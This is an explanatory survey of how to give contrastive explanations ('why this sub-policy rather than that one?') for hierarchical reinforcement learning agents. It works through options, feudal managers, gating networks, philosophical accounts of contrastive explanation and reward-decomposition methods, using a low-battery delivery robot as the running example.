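# Contrastive explanation of choices made by hierarchical reinforcement learning policies

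## What is a hierarchical policy, and where does it make choices?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A hierarchical agent has several sub-policies, each good for one stretch of behaviour, rather than one big rule that picks every small movement. A higher-level part called the selector puts one of the sub-policies in control. A contrastive explanation of such an agent gives the reason it used one sub-policy rather than another. To give that reason, we need to know where the choice was made and what else the agent could have chosen, and both vary considerably between designs.

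The running example is a delivery robot that is low on battery while carrying a parcel through a building. It has three sub-policies: CHARGE drives to the charger and docks, DELIVER takes the parcel to the recipient's door, and RETURN TO DEPOT drives back with the parcel still on board. The robot selects CHARGE, and the person waiting for the parcel wants to know why.

### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes the *state* $s$, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, this includes its position, its battery level and whether it has a parcel. The agent then takes one *primitive action* $a$, such as "move left". The environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*, which might be positive when the robot hands over a parcel and negative when it gets stranded in a corridor. If the next state and reward depend only on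 the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process (MDP).

The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each primitive action in each state. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state $s$ onward, including for the first action. A *flat* policy maps states directly to primitive actions, without sub-policies.

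### Options and the call-and-return loop

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the sub-policy a form that much later work still uses. They call it an *option*, and it has three parts:

- an initiation set $I$, the states in which the option may start;
- a sub-policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which picks primitive actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

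One of their examples, a hand-written routine for docking with a battery charger, is close to CHARGE. The routine might start only in states where the charger is within sight. It would terminate with probability 1 once the robot has docked, and also in any state outside the initiation set, so it would end if the robot lost sight of the charger.

The agent runs its options in a loop called call-and-return. The selector picks an option from those that can start in the current state. That option's sub-policy picks a primitive action, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the option ends with probability $\beta_o(s')$. The sub-policy keeps picking actions until the option ends, and then control returns to the selector, which picks again. Sutton and colleagues also treat a primitive action as an option that lasts exactly one step, so a selector can choose between "move left" and DELIVER.

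Initiation sets limit which options the selector can choose from in a given state. The four-room grid world that Sutton and colleagues use as a test case has eight options for walking to a hallway, but only two can start in any one place. The selector does not reject the other six, because it could not have chosen them. Likewise, if DELIVER can start only with a parcel on board, a robot that drives to the charger without a parcel has not chosen charging over delivering.

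With options, the primitive action also depends on which option is active, not just on the state. As Sutton and colleagues point out, an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may prescribe different actions in the same intermediate state. The robot may turn left at a junction under CHARGE and right under DELIVER with identical sensor readings, so the readings alone cannot explain the turn.

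### What an option is worth

The *option value* extends the action value to choices that last for a while:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k}) \,\big]$$

The expectation is over all possible outcomes of starting option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$. The reward terms are the rewards received while the option runs, which for DELIVER would be the penalty for driving and the reward for the handover. The option's duration, $k$, is random because corridors get blocked and because the termination condition is a probability.

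$V(s_{t+k})$ is the value of the state the agent is in when the option ends, assuming that the selector keeps choosing as usual. If $\mu(o' \mid s')$ is the probability that the selector picks option $o'$ in state $s'$, then $V(s')$ is the average of the option values $Q(s',o')$, weighted by those probabilities. The factor $\gamma^k$ multiplies the value of the final state by $\gamma$ for each step the option took. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 81 per cent of that value remains after a two-step option and about 35 per cent after a ten-step option, so a slow option can have a lower value than a quick one that ends in the same good state.

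The last term is easy to overlook, but in the robot's case it may matter most. CHARGE can earn no reward while it runs and still have the highest value of the three, because a full battery increases the reward the robot can expect later. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) distinguishes a segment value, which counts reward only until the current goal is done, from a continual value, which also includes what the agent can expect afterwards. If two actions complete the goal for the same reward but one leaves the agent trapped somewhere useless, they may have the same segment value, but their continual values will differ.

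$Q(s,o)$ combines the reward expected while the option runs with the reward expected after it ends, so the total alone doesn't show which of the two accounts for a difference between options. MAXQ, an older framework, keeps them separate. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes MAXQ as splitting the value of a subtask into the value of completing it and a "completion function", the reward expected after it ends.

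### Policies over options

The simplest selector is a *policy over options*, the $\mu(o \mid s)$ above. It chooses one option from a list, and only when the previous option has ended. It may take the option with the highest $Q(s,o)$, or it may be a learned probability distribution or, as Klissarov and colleagues note, a hand-written program.

Options can be hand-written too, as the hallway options were, but Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed in *The Option-Critic Architecture* how to learn the sub-policies, termination conditions and selector together from the task reward alone. The designer fixes only the number of options. Every option can start in every state, so the selector always chooses from the same set. Training pushes each sub-policy towards actions that raise the overall return. It also makes the running option more likely to end in states where it is worth less than the selector's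 average, $Q(s,o) < V(s)$.

Options learned this way tend to get shorter during training, because primitive actions alone are enough to solve any MDP and so nothing in the task reward keeps options long. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the comparison to make options last longer. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways in which such options degenerate. A single option can end up solving the whole task, which leaves the selector no real choice to explain. The selector can also switch at every step, in which case it is effectively choosing primitive actions.

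Learned options also have no labels. When Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options on the Atari game Seaquest, they saw that one specialised in sequences with the "up" button and the other in sequences with "down". Their main Atari runs used eight options, and the method does not guarantee that any of them matches a behaviour a person would call CHARGE. Naming the robot's sub-policies assumes that somebody built it with sub-policies that fit those names.

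### Managers that set goals

Feudal methods, which go back to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in the early 1990s, use goals instead of options. A manager sets a subgoal, and a worker chooses primitive actions to achieve it. The two levels learn from different rewards. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a study of how to specify rewards for both levels, describes the manager as receiving the task reward and the worker as receiving a separate pseudo-reward for progress towards the subgoal. Some skills can be expressed as options but not as goals. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of driving in a circle, a skill with no goal state.

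*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) presents h-DQN, the feudal design closest to the robot. Its manager, called the "meta-controller", picks one goal from a given set and keeps it until the worker reaches it or the episode ends. In the paper's smallest test, the agent moves along a chain of six states, any of which can be a goal. It earns a reward of 1 if it visits the far end before finishing at the near end, and 0.01 if it goes straight to the near end. Ordinary Q-learning learned to collect only the 0.01, while the hierarchical agent learned to pick goals towards the far end and averaged about 0.13.

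Kulkarni and colleagues' equation for the h-DQN meta-controller values a goal by adding up the rewards on the way without discounting them, then adding the later value multiplied by $\gamma$ once, however many steps the worker took. The option value above multiplies the later value by $\gamma^k$. h-DQN's formula therefore discounts a slow trip to the charger less, and two robots with the same rewards could rank CHARGE and DELIVER differently just because one uses h-DQN's formula and the other uses the option value.

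In the FeUdal Networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues, a goal is a direction in a learned space of internal features. The manager emits a new direction at every step, and the worker acts on the sum of the recent ones over a horizon of ten steps, so its instructions usually change gradually. The manager can emit any direction, so there is no fixed list of alternatives to compare. We also need to work out what a direction means before we can ask why the manager set one goal rather than another. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried this for the game Montezuma's Revenge by looking for the later state that best fitted each goal, and found that these states clustered at useful waypoints in the first room.

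In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) built a selector that falls between choosing from a list and choosing from an open space. They wrote five reward functions for the dungeon game NetHack, which reward exploring the map, going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating and gaining experience. The selector chooses a weight for each function and how long the worker pursues the weighted sum, from 1 to 128 steps. Matthews and colleagues remark that flat methods are still the usual choice when agents learn online, which may partly explain why so few explanation studies deal with hierarchical policies.

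### Gates

A *gate* scores every sub-policy at every step and has no memory of a commitment. Many gates come from robot control and imitation learning, where the sub-policies go by the name of "experts", but the structure carries over. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), a work on imitating varied demonstrations, writes it as

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, z)$$

where $o$ is the current observation (not an option) and $z$ is the number of an expert. The gate $p(z \mid o)$ draws one expert, and that expert supplies the action.

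Other gates mix the experts' outputs. In *Generalist AI Control* (2026), the gate turns its scores $g_i$ into weights $\alpha_i = e^{g_i} / \sum_j e^{g_j}$, which add up to one, and uses them to combine the outputs of all the experts. *MCP* (2019) combines its sub-policies multiplicatively (it calls them "primitives", a term unrelated to primitive actions) and lists temporal abstraction as future work. With a mixing gate, the question "why CHARGE rather than DELIVER?" may rest on a false assumption, because the robot may be doing some of each.

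A gate that can switch experts at every step may not do so. *MPC-Net* (2019) trained a gate over eight experts for a legged robot. The trotting gait used three of them, with a mixture of two for one pair of legs, and a slow walk used four, one for each swinging leg. The gate switched exactly when the pattern of feet on the ground changed. The resulting behavior looks much like that of a set of options with sensible termination conditions, although the gate has no such conditions.

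### Selecting, ending and acting

An agent with a hierarchical policy can make a choice at three points: when a sub-policy takes control, when it gives up control, and when it picks a primitive action in between. Murphy's 2026 note represents these choices with a goal $g$, a yes-or-no "done" signal $d$ and an action $a$, respectively. The agent keeps its current goal while $d = 0$ and consults the goal selector only when $d = 1$.

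The options framework has the same joints, and they show when one writes down what a running option is worth on arrival in a new state $s'$:

$$U(o,s') = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

The current option either continues or ends, and if it ends, the selector chooses again. The selector $\mu$, the termination condition $\beta_o$ and the sub-policy $\pi_o$ are separate functions, and the reason for a behaviour can lie in any of them. The question "Why did the robot go to charge instead of delivering?" is about the selector. If the robot leaves the charger with the battery half full, the reason lies in the termination condition of CHARGE. If it turns left at the junction, the reason lies in the sub-policy.

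People will not sort their questions this way. For example, someone who sees the robot halfway to the charger and asks why it is going there is asking about a choice the selector made earlier, in a different state, perhaps with a different battery reading. Under call-and-return, the present state can explain only why the robot has not stopped going there.

Designs also differ in what determines when a sub-policy stops. Option-critic learns a termination condition for each option, h-DQN tests whether the worker has reached the goal, and the selector of Matthews and colleagues fixes the duration in advance. With a gate, a sub-policy stops when another outscores it, so continuing is a new choice at every step. Continuing an option is also a choice at every step if the agent may interrupt it early, as Sutton and colleagues also consider.

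Some choices are random. In their Atari tests, Bacon and colleagues had the selector pick an option at random with probability 0.05, even after training. For about one selection in twenty, the correct answer to "why this option?" is therefore that it was picked at random.

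## What does it mean to ask why one sub-policy was chosen rather than another?

"Why did the robot go to charge?" could mean "Why did it charge rather than bring me my parcel?" or "Why did it charge rather than take the parcel back to the depot?", and the two questions may have different answers. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people who ask why something happened have a foil in mind even when they don't mention it. They also expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and find a cause more satisfying than a probability. Even if it were true, "The selector picks CHARGE in 83 per cent of such states" would be a poor answer to the person waiting for the parcel.

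### The difference condition

The foil determines which causes are worth mentioning. Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India that had two causes, a drought and the government's failure to store food. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why the famine was in India rather than in another country with the same drought, but the failure to store food might.

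Lipton's *difference condition* requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart on the foil's side. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a visit to Oxford. Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, "It went to charge because CHARGE could start there" passes Lewis's test but doesn't explain the choice if DELIVER could also start there.

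Some philosophers think that "why P rather than Q?" is just "why P?" and "why not Q?" put together. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues against this with an example of Lipton's. A preference for contemporary plays can explain why someone saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, even if the person hates the theatre and we have no idea why they went. The contrastive question lets us assume that they saw one of the two. Likewise, someone who asks why the robot chose CHARGE rather than DELIVER lets us assume that it was going to do one or the other. This makes the question easier to answer, but the answer may leave out a lot, such as the fact that RETURN TO DEPOT was a close second.

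A specific foil also helps find faults. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also help the car run normally, so a complete explanation of the smoke might lead the owner to remove something the engine needs. An explanation of why the car smokes rather than running normally is more likely to identify the part to repair.

Lipton admits that his rule is incomplete. It works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two harvests. It is harder to apply to why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer. A selector that picked CHARGE in one state presents the same difficulty. Lipton also leaves open what to say when there are several differences and some favour the foil, as when the battery favours CHARGE and an urgent deadline favours DELIVER.

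### Miller's structural definition

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) deals with the single-case problem with a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. We can give a variable a value it did not have and compute what follows, so we don't need a second actual case.

Let $\varphi$ be the fact, $\psi$ the foil and $X$ a set of variables. In this framework, a cause is a smallest set of facts such that, if they had been different and certain other things had stayed the same, the outcome would not have occurred. The pair $\langle X = x,\ X = y \rangle$ is a contrastive cause of $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$ if:

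1. $X = x$ is at least part of a cause of $\varphi$ in the actual situation;
2. $\psi$ is false in the actual situation;
3. $X = y$ is at least part of a cause of $\psi$ in some hypothetical situation that the model allows;
4. $x$ and $y$ have no values in common;
5. no larger set of variables satisfies the first four conditions.

Condition 4 is the difference condition. Miller's example is a program that identifies small animals from features such as legs, eyes and wings. It classifies an image as a bee rather than a fly because the animal has a stinger, which flies lack, and four wings instead of two. Having six legs is also a cause of the classification, but flies have six legs too. If the foil is a beetle, the number of eyes also becomes relevant, since bees have five eyes and beetles two in Miller's simplified table.

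Now suppose that the robot's selector picks DELIVER if the battery has enough charge to reach the recipient's door. If not, it picks RETURN TO DEPOT if the delivery deadline has passed and CHARGE if it hasn't. The battery is too low and the deadline hasn't passed, so the robot picks CHARGE. It chose CHARGE rather than DELIVER because of the battery, but it chose CHARGE rather than RETURN TO DEPOT because of the deadline. The low battery can't explain the second contrast, because the selector picks RETURN TO DEPOT only when the battery is too low as well.

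Miller's definition of an explanation, unlike that of a cause, also depends on what the questioner knows. An explanation should leave out facts the questioner already knows, and it may need to include part of the rule. Someone who can see the battery light but doesn't know the rule needs to be told that the robot won't start a delivery without enough charge for the trip. Miller adds that giving complete explanations of both the fact and the foil doesn't answer a contrastive question, because it doesn't identify the difference between them.

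### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

Miller distinguishes counterfactual questions ("why P rather than Q?") from bi-factual questions ("why P this time but Q last time?"). A bi-factual question about the robot would be why it charged today when it made a delivery yesterday with the same battery reading. Both events happened, so we can compare the two records. In 2021, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that answered bi-factual questions.

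*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did, from counterfactual questions, which are hypothetical and about something it did not do. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes how to alter the past to get a different outcome, while a contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome occurred instead of another.

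"With more charge, the robot would have delivered the parcel" and "if it had tried to deliver, it would have got stranded" are both counterfactuals. The statement about charge identifies something that affected the selector's choice. The statement about getting stranded may be true even if that danger had no effect on the choice. The selector might have picked CHARGE because its training included a large reward for docking.

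Counterfactuals can still supply the reason when the agent's choice depends on them. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules nurses and tries to avoid penalties for breaking rules. To explain an assignment, the program identifies the penalties that would follow without it. Zelda, for example, prefers the day shift, and going against a nurse's preference carries a three-point penalty, so her preference is a good reason for her day shifts. This explanation works because the scheduler selects schedules by their penalties, whereas a learned selector may not have made any such comparison.

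### The foils that a hierarchy allows

With a flat policy, the foil can be another primitive action or another policy. A hierarchy adds two more possibilities, another sub-policy and stopping the current one:

| Foil | Example | Where to look for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another sub-policy in the same state | Why CHARGE rather than DELIVER? | The selector, in the state where it chose |
| Stopping the current sub-policy now | Why keep charging rather than stop? | The termination condition, or the gate if there is one |
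| Another primitive action within the same sub-policy | Why take this corridor to the charger rather than that one? | The sub-policy, in the current state |
| A wholly different policy | Why does this robot behave differently from the old one? | All the states where the two policies differ |

The foil must also be a sub-policy the agent could have chosen, so initiation sets matter too. Miller's third condition excludes impossible foils, and he suggests telling a questioner who asks about one that it was not feasible.

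Researchers have studied the "different policy" foil for flat policies. Yao and colleagues look for *diverging states*, in which two policies tend to take different actions and those actions tend to lead to different next states. Their method runs one policy and, wherever the two diverge, splits the run to follow both. It then groups the diverging states with simple rules, because a list of thousands of states would be hard to read. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) uses a policy the user already knows as the foil, such as what they would have done without the agent. The explanation refers back to that policy wherever the agent's policy agrees with it.

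For hierarchical policies, we also have to decide which level to compare. A robot running CHARGE and another running DELIVER may drive down the same corridor for a minute before their primitive actions differ, even though their selectors have already chosen different sub-policies.

Some questions are about a habit rather than a single choice. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that plays the same song for 10 per cent of requests. Each of those recommendations may be reasonable on its own, so explaining them individually misses the problem. The paper proposes measuring a behaviour as a number computed from the policy, then explaining why that number is high. For the robot, the number might be the average probability of choosing CHARGE over a fixed set of states with a half-full battery. The paper discusses how to adapt three existing explanation methods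 to do this, but does not implement any of the adaptations.

### Why left rather than right?

Suppose the robot turns left at a junction on its way to the charger, and someone asks why it didn't turn right. If the charger is on the left and the recipient's door is on the right, they probably want to know why the robot is charging rather than delivering, which is a question about the selector. But if turning right would also lead to the charger, they may want to know why the robot took the left-hand route, which is a question about the sub-policy CHARGE.

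We can narrow this down by checking what each sub-policy would do at the junction:

- If CHARGE almost never turns right there and DELIVER usually does, the selector's choice separates the two turns. We should then look at the state in which the selector picked CHARGE, which may have been several corridors earlier.
- If CHARGE often turns right there and DELIVER does not, the difference arises within CHARGE, so we should look at the state at the junction. Perhaps something was blocking the right-hand route.
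- If both sub-policies often turn right, the question is ambiguous, and it's best to ask the questioner which alternative they meant.
- If both sub-policies would turn left, the choice of CHARGE over DELIVER made no difference to the turn. "It turned left because it needed to charge" then fails the difference condition, even if the robot did need to charge.

*Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) is one of the few works that explain the levels of a hierarchy separately. It is about robots that plan tasks with human teammates. The upper-level explanations are about options, which the paper treats as the robot's intents. The lower-level explanations consist of features added to or deleted from each state.

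### Winikoff's method for hand-written hierarchies

Winikoff gives an exact procedure for finding the reasons that separate a fact from a foil in the choices of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These agents have explicit beliefs and goals and choose among plans written by a programmer. He represents the plans as a *goal-plan tree*, with actions as its leaves and goals above them. An AND goal requires the agent to complete every branch below it, either in a fixed sequence or in any order, while an OR goal requires it to choose one branch.

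Branches can have conditions, and each action has a precondition and a postcondition. There are three kinds of OR goal. In the first, the agent may choose freely among the available branches. In the second, it must take the first available branch in a fixed order. In the third, the conditions ensure that only one branch can ever be available.

Winikoff's main example is an agent that wants coffee:

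- **Get coffee** (OR)
  - **Kitchen coffee** (AND, in sequence): get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get the coffee. Getting a card is itself an OR goal, with the agent's own card and a colleague's card as the options.
  - **Office coffee** (AND, in sequence): go to the office of a colleague called Ann, get a coffee pod, get the coffee. Ann has to be in.
  - **Shop coffee** (AND, in sequence): go to the shop, pay, get the coffee. The agent needs money.

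The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It also had money and could have used a colleague's card, but Ann was out. Why did it get its own card? Winikoff's method builds the full answer from three types of *explanatory factor*: desires, beliefs and preferences, which he calls "valuings". The method finds six factors:

1. The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
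3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent got its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the method removes reasons that apply equally to both. It drops any goal above both actions in the tree, along with that goal's conditions. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner would have asked about those actions if they had been surprising.

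The agent chose between the fact and the foil at their *closest common ancestor*, the lowest goal above both, so the method keeps the preferences and failed conditions that affected the choice there. In the coffee example, this ancestor is the goal of getting a staff card. The method drops factors 1, 3, 4 and 6 because they are about choices higher up the tree. The resulting explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

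Other foils can give very different results. If we ask why the agent got its own card rather than going to the shop, the closest common ancestor is the top goal, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including the preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. So the method can keep irrelevant reasons from below the point of choice, even though it removes shared reasons from above it.

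Winikoff also gives a test for a *valid foil*, which should be something the agent could have done instead of the fact but did not. The fact and the foil must lie on different branches of an OR goal, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. Going to the shop is a valid foil for getting the card, but paying at the shop is not, because the agent would have to go there first. Going to the shop is also not a valid foil for going to the kitchen, because the agent chose kitchen coffee before it got the card.

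If the questioner doesn't name a foil, the method finds every valid one and combines the answers. This is cautious, but it can make the explanation as long as it was before. For "why did you get your own card?", the valid foils include going to the shop, so the explanation again includes all six factors.

A guessed foil can also be the wrong one. Another of Winikoff's examples is a search-and-rescue drone that has agreed to guide a responder but flies to a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation is that the drone flew to the station *instead of charging* because it was not there yet. This doesn't help someone who wanted to know why the drone wasn't guiding the responder, because it leaves out the low battery.

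Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five and between two and five branches below each goal, settings he based on an existing tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action and every valid foil, he compared the number of factors in the two explanations. The median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant once the full one had more than about ten factors, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter on two existing trees, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics. These tests measured only length, and Winikoff's study with people had more mixed results.

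### What carries over to learned hierarchies

A selector resembles an OR goal with a sub-policy on each branch, and an initiation set resembles a condition on a branch. We can therefore use the closest common ancestor to find the relevant choice, and require that the foil was available when the agent made that choice. Winikoff has not tested his method on learned policies, though, and the two settings differ in some important ways.

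Each action node in a goal-plan tree has one place, but in a learned hierarchy "turn right" may be possible under every sub-policy. We therefore need to work out which sub-policy's "turn right" the questioner means before we can find the common ancestor. Some hierarchies have no list of branches. For example, the manager in Vezhnevets and colleagues' FeUdal Networks can set a goal in any direction.

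The biggest problem is that a learned selector has no written conditions or preferences to cite in an explanation. In the option-critic method of Bacon and colleagues, every option can start in every state, so the selector never rejects an option because a condition failed. The only explanation left is that the selector preferred CHARGE to DELIVER, which restates the choice.

Winikoff suggests modelling an agent's observed behaviour as a graph and using it to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent, as other researchers have already done for ordinary "why?" questions. However, beliefs and intentions that fit the behaviour may not match the computation that produced it. Many learned selectors compute option values, such as $Q(s, \text{CHARGE})$ and $Q(s, \text{DELIVER})$, which are closer to preferences. The difference between these two values shows how strongly the selector favours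 CHARGE, but we still need to find out what makes up that difference.

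## What do the agent's value estimates say about choosing a sub-policy and staying with it?

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is low and its selector always takes the option with the highest value. The values are 3.5 for CHARGE, 2 for RETURN TO DEPOT and 1 for DELIVER, so the robot goes to charge. The selector ranks CHARGE above DELIVER because the difference $Q(s,\text{CHARGE}) - Q(s,\text{DELIVER}) = 2.5$ is positive, but that difference is a poor answer for the person waiting for the parcel.

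The difference of 2.5 has meaning only within the robot's own reward scheme. If the designer had made every reward ten times larger, the robot would behave the same way, but the difference would be 25. The number also doesn't show what caused the difference, which could be the danger of a flat battery, a blocked corridor on the way to the recipient, or a bonus that the designer added for docking.

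### Splitting a value into kinds of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding several parts together. The robot's reward might consist of a payment for each delivery, a penalty for a flat battery and a small cost for every time step. Ordinary training adds these up before the agent learns from them, while *reward decomposition* keeps them apart. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars introduced the idea in 2003 as a way to divide a task among several learners, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted it to explanation. Their agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each kind of reward $c$, and the total value is the sum of these components:

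$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues worked with flat policies, so their values are for primitive actions. The same sum works for options, because an option value is an expected total of rewards and we can add up a total in any order. Each component $Q_c(s,o)$ is an option value that counts only rewards of kind $c$, and $V_c(s)$ is the matching component of the state value. Here are the robot's values in the low-battery state:

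| Option | Delivery | Flat battery | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARGE | 6.5 | −1 | −2 | 3.5 |
| DELIVER | 8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| RETURN TO DEPOT | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

DELIVER has the highest delivery value and a large battery penalty, because the robot would probably hand over the parcel and then run out of power on the way back. CHARGE also has a high delivery value, because the robot keeps the parcel while it charges and would normally deliver it afterwards.

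### Reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations

To compare two choices, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the components one by one. They call the resulting list a *reward difference explanation*, or RDX:

$$\Delta_c(s,o_1,o_2) = Q_c(s,o_1) - Q_c(s,o_2)$$

A positive entry is a reason for choosing $o_1$ over $o_2$, and a negative entry is a reason against it. In the order delivery, flat battery, time, the robot's differences are:

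- CHARGE rather than DELIVER: (−1.5, +5, −1), total +2.5
- CHARGE rather than RETURN TO DEPOT: (+3.5, −0.5, −1.5), total +1.5

Three numbers are easy to read, but real reward functions can have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had over ten. They therefore define a shorter answer, the *minimal sufficient explanation* or MSX, which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen option:

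$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part, $\text{MSX}^+$, is the smallest set of reasons whose sum is greater than $d$. We can find it by adding the positive reasons from the largest down until they exceed $d$. The negative part, $\text{MSX}^-$, explains why all of those reasons are necessary. It uses the sum that remains when we leave out the weakest reason in $\text{MSX}^+$:

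$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

$\text{MSX}^-$ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size is greater than $v$. If several sets tie for smallest, $\text{MSX}^-$ is the one with the largest total. If the chosen option is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, since there is no trade-off to explain.

Compared with DELIVER, CHARGE has disadvantages that add up to 2.5. The battery reason alone is worth 5, so $\text{MSX}^+$ contains only the battery. Because $\text{MSX}^+$ has only one reason, $v$ is zero and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains only the largest disadvantage, the later delivery. In words, the robot went to charge rather than deliver because it would probably have run out of power, and this outweighed getting the parcel to you sooner.

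When the foil is RETURN TO DEPOT, the disadvantages of charging add up to 2, but the delivery reason alone is worth 3.5. The robot went to charge rather than back to the depot because it can still deliver your parcel after charging, and this outweighed the extra time. The reason has changed with the foil, although the robot's choice and its values are the same. The battery is the decisive reason for charging rather than delivering, but it counts slightly against charging when the alternative is returning to the depot.

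Delivery is the largest component of CHARGE's value, at 6.5, but it counts against charging when CHARGE is compared with the foil, DELIVER. Someone who looked only at CHARGE might wrongly conclude that the robot went to charge for the sake of the delivery.

Reward differences satisfy Lipton's difference condition in one respect, because anything that contributes equally to both options cancels out. But they are not causes in Miller's sense. "It would have run out of power" describes an expected outcome. It leaves out the battery reading of 12 per cent and the location of the recipient's office at the far end of the building, which would have had to be different for the robot to deliver.

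The components also leave out timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) raises this objection, and instead splits the value by the future time step at which the agent expects each reward. A hierarchy has an obvious place to make a coarser cut, at the end of the option, where MAXQ also divides its values. Klissarov and colleagues describe an *option model* with two parts, which give the expected reward while the option runs and the discounted probability that it ends in each state. With such a model, we could split each component into what comes before and after that point:

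$$Q_c(s,o) = R_c(s,o) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,o)\, V_c(s')$$

For CHARGE, the delivery value of 6.5 would all be in the second term. This may be what the person waiting for the parcel most wants to know, because it means the robot still plans to deliver it. For DELIVER, most of the 8 would be in the first term. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe their decomposition as "orthogonal and complementary" to the decomposition over time common in hierarchical methods, but they did not combine the two.

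### The components must assume the same future

A sum of components explains a choice only if every component is about the same future behaviour. An earlier method called HRA, which its inventors designed to speed up learning, violates this condition. It updates each component towards

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

so each component assumes that the agent will next do whatever is best for that one kind of reward. If the robot learned this way, the battery component of DELIVER might assume that it would go and charge after the handover, while the delivery component assumed that it would collect another parcel. The robot can't do both.

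Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule called drQ instead. It first finds the next action with the highest *total* value and then updates every component as if the agent will take that action:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. They proved that if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, each component converges to its correct value under the best overall policy. The proof does not cover neural networks. For options, we would replace $a^+$ with the best next option and $\gamma$ with $\gamma^k$, and let $r_c$ be the discounted reward of kind $c$ collected while the option ran.

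They compared the methods in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could calculate the true components. The components from a neural-network version of drQ were very close to the true ones, but those from HRA were not. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up, so it collected neither the treasure nor the gold. The decomposed values showed that the gold component of every other action included gold the agent might fetch later, while stepping up to the treasure would end the episode. The agent therefore valued hitting the wall as though it would go on to collect both the treasure and the gold.

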